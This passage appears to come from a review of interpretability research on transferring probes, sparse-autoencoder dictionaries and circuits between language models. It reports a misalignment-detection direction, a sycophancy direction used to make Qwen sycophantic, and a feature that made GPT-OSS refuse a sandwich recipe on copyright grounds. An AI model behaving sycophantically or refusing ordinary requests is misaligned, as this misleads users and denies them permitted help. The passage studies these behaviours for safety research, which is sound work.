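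The carried directions were better at detecting misalignment. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they distinguished the fine-tuned version's activations from the original's with 72 to 93 percent accuracy, although some of these estimates were very uncertain.

### Training one dictionary on several models

Carrying a whole SAE dictionary is harder than carrying one direction, because even two SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different features. Researchers can avoid having to match dictionaries by training a single one on several models from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for this called a crosscoder. For two models with activations x₁ and x₂ on the same text, it calculates one set of feature activations and uses them to reconstruct both:

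f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)
x₁ ≈ D₁f + b₁,  x₂ ≈ D₂f + b₂

Each feature has a direction in each model, given by a column of D₁ and a column of D₂. If one of these columns is close to zero, the feature belongs to only one model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, and the two shared the rest. Most shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed how the model used those concepts.

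In a separate test on three models of increasing size, all three shared features in their early layers and in their later layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

Crosscoder training favours shared features, so the number a crosscoder finds is a biased measure of universality. If the dictionary has room for one more feature, a shared feature that removes 3 units of error from each of two models reduces the total by 6. Training will therefore favour it over a feature that removes 5 units from one model and none from the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed this bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned the shared concepts before those found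 in only one model.

### How four models select the same features

Ordinary crosscoders need activations from every model at once, which makes them awkward for studying a single model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, designed a dictionary that each model can also use alone. They trained it on four base transformers with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Training works as follows:

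1. Each model splits the text into its own tokens. An algorithm finds the points where all four have covered the same stretch of text and takes an activation from each model there.
2. Each model's own encoder turns its activation into a list of feature strengths.
3. The method divides each list by its length, adds the four lists and selects the features with the highest totals. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone.
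4. Each model's decoder reconstructs its activation from its own strengths for the selected features. It must also reconstruct the activation from the other models' strengths, after rescaling.

The division in step 3 prevents a model with large activations from dominating the total. Suppose two models give three features the strengths (0, 30, 40) and (4, 3, 0). Adding these directly gives (4, 33, 40), so the third feature has the largest total even though only the first model activates it. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length, 50 for the first and 5 for the second, gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). The totals are then 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, so the second feature, which both models activate, has the largest total.

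When each model selected features alone, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3 percent of the variance in its activations. SAEs trained separately for each model explained 83.1 percent, so sharing retained 96.6 percent of their performance. The models also tended to select the same features. Of the 128 that each selected for a piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

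Labels transferred fairly well. Ognev and colleagues had an automatic system label each feature, then scored how clearly the label matched the text that activated it. Labels that scored at least 0.9 in one or more models averaged 0.85 across all four. Only a minority of labels were this clear, but the same was true of the separate SAEs.

The features' functions matched less closely between models. Scores for how the features relate to inputs and outputs correlated at only about 0.5. Two models can therefore activate the same feature on similar text but use it differently, and Ognev and colleagues claim only partial functional alignment.

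### Attaching a hybrid to the finished dictionary

Agreement among these four models is weak evidence of universality, because the training procedure directly rewards it. The models are also all transformers and probably learned from similar text. Ognev and colleagues ran a better test by attaching Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, to the dictionary. They trained a new encoder and decoder for the hybrid but froze the original four models' part of the dictionary, so the features could not adjust to fit the new model.

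When the four transformers selected the features, the dictionary explained 75.1 percent of the variance in the hybrid's activations, or 93.7 percent of what the hybrid's own SAE explained. When the hybrid alone selected them, the dictionary explained 97.2 percent of what the SAE did. But if the hybrid never selected features alone during training, the dictionary explained only 34.9 percent of the variance when the hybrid did so later.

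The hybrid's feature strengths also correlated with those of the original models about as well as those models' did with one another. For six features that Ognev and colleagues had checked closely, the hybrid responded to the same kinds of text as the transformers.

This is some of the best evidence that a labelled dictionary can be reused on a different architecture, but the hybrid still has some ordinary attention, and the dictionary covers only one depth of each model. Training also pushed the hybrid's encoder towards features that the transformers had selected, so the method itself produced part of the overlap in selection. Explained variance can't show whether the dictionary captures what the hybrid learned, because SAEs explain much of the variance even in untrained models. Attaching an untrained copy of the hybrid to the dictionary would show how much of the result depends on learning.

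Attaching ordinary transformers to the dictionary worked even better. The dictionary explained slightly more variance for an instruction-tuned Llama and a Hunyuan model from another laboratory than those models' own SAEs did.

### A cheaper alignment

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, linked new models to a labelled SAE without training another. Their "atlas" was a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 labelled features. They ran Gemma and the new model on the same sentences, recorded the strongest activation of every feature and neuron in each sentence, and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. A researcher can then choose atlas features for a concept such as chess and find the matching direction in the new model.

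To test this, Puri and colleagues took 454 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tried to identify each one from sentences about the concept it represented. They converted the sentences into atlas features and used the rotation to rank the 454 neurons. The right neuron almost always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, compared with 0.015 for a random ordering. However, they had kept only neurons that had reliable descriptions and responded strongly to the test sentences, so the task was easier than finding an arbitrary neuron.

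The type of map mattered a lot. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.85 when fitted on 10,000 sentences but only 0.03 when fitted on 500,000, while the rotation kept improving with more data.

Puri and colleagues also steered models with directions from the atlas. They measured how much steering raised the share of outputs about a concept, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. In GPT-2, atlas directions achieved 24% and random ones about 1%. In Llama, where they steered five layers at once, atlas directions achieved 85% and random ones about 2%. Unlike most of the directions that Syed carried between models, these had effects that random directions did not reproduce.

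A rotation is good enough for finding and steering concepts, but it describes the new model less completely. Ognev and colleagues used a similar linear alignment to attach the Qwen3.5 hybrid to their dictionary. This explained 67 percent as much variance as the hybrid's own SAE, while a newly trained encoder and decoder explained 97 percent as much.

### Features found in only one model

The features that models don't share may matter most for AI safety, since they could reveal behaviour that earlier models lacked. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore changed the crosscoder to counteract its bias towards shared features. They reserved 5 percent of the dictionary for each model, so that these features could help reconstruct only that model's activations. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but also produced more false positives.

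They then compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. One feature reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In another comparison, a feature found only in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made it decline to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse on copyright grounds to give a sandwich recipe. The researchers hadn't known about this difference beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody was looking for.

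To check that a feature was specific to one model, they used a separate linear map to transfer its direction to the other, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the results were. The main examples got the lowest possible similarity rating. This shows the direction had no working linear counterpart in the other model, but that model could still contain information about the concept or represent it differently.

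Most of the features in the reserved sections did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, earlier work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, likewise found that features exclusive to one model tended to activate often and respond to several unrelated things. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results also depended on the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the American one was missing from some. They recommend the method for finding possible differences, which researchers should then test in other ways.

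Models can share features despite the reserved sections. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy direction found in Llama by other methods, expressed it through the shared features and used it to steer Qwen, which became sycophantic in a very similar way.

### Comparing and carrying circuits

Even if two models share features, those features could belong to different circuits. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the joint approach to computation across several layers in pairs of large vision models. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use a feature in one layer to predict what later layers will add. For each class of image, such as "rabbit", they looked for features in both models' circuits.

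A few hundred shared features per pair recovered 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training of the second. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but formed part of only one model's circuit, so the models could draw on the same features but weight them differently. As with crosscoders, joint training encourages sharing, but accuracy is a stricter test than reconstruction because it tests whether the shared features are enough to produce the right answer.

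The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for multi-step tasks differed between families of models with about 1 billion parameters. If the same is true of much larger models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyse each model separately. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) proposes a shortcut, a learned map between the components of two models that predicts the second model's circuit from the first's. Researchers would still need to test whether the predicted components are enough to preserve the second model's behaviour on the task.

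### What researchers save

Every method here needs activations from the new model, so none can work through an interface that returns only text. Carrying a tool over mainly reduces the number of labels needed. On ARC, a carried correctness direction took the place of about 25 labelled questions, which a person could write in an afternoon. A new direction built in the new model from 200 labelled questions would work better. Carrying helps more when labels are scarce. A sentiment probe carried over using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews.

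Reusing a dictionary saves more, because tens of thousands of features would otherwise need new descriptions. Attaching a model to SharedSAE keeps the existing descriptions, but researchers still have to train a full encoder and decoder and run the original models to guide the training. Atlas-Alignment avoids that training too, but gives a rougher description. Puri and colleagues estimate that it makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper.

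On a new architecture, researchers would also have to decide which activations to pair. This is fairly simple for two left-to-right models, but a diffusion model's activations change at every step.

A tool carried from one model to another can also find only what researchers already knew to look for. For example, Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models represented the share of tokens still masked. No probe carried from GPT-2 would detect this, and a dictionary built from left-to-right models would probably have no feature for it.
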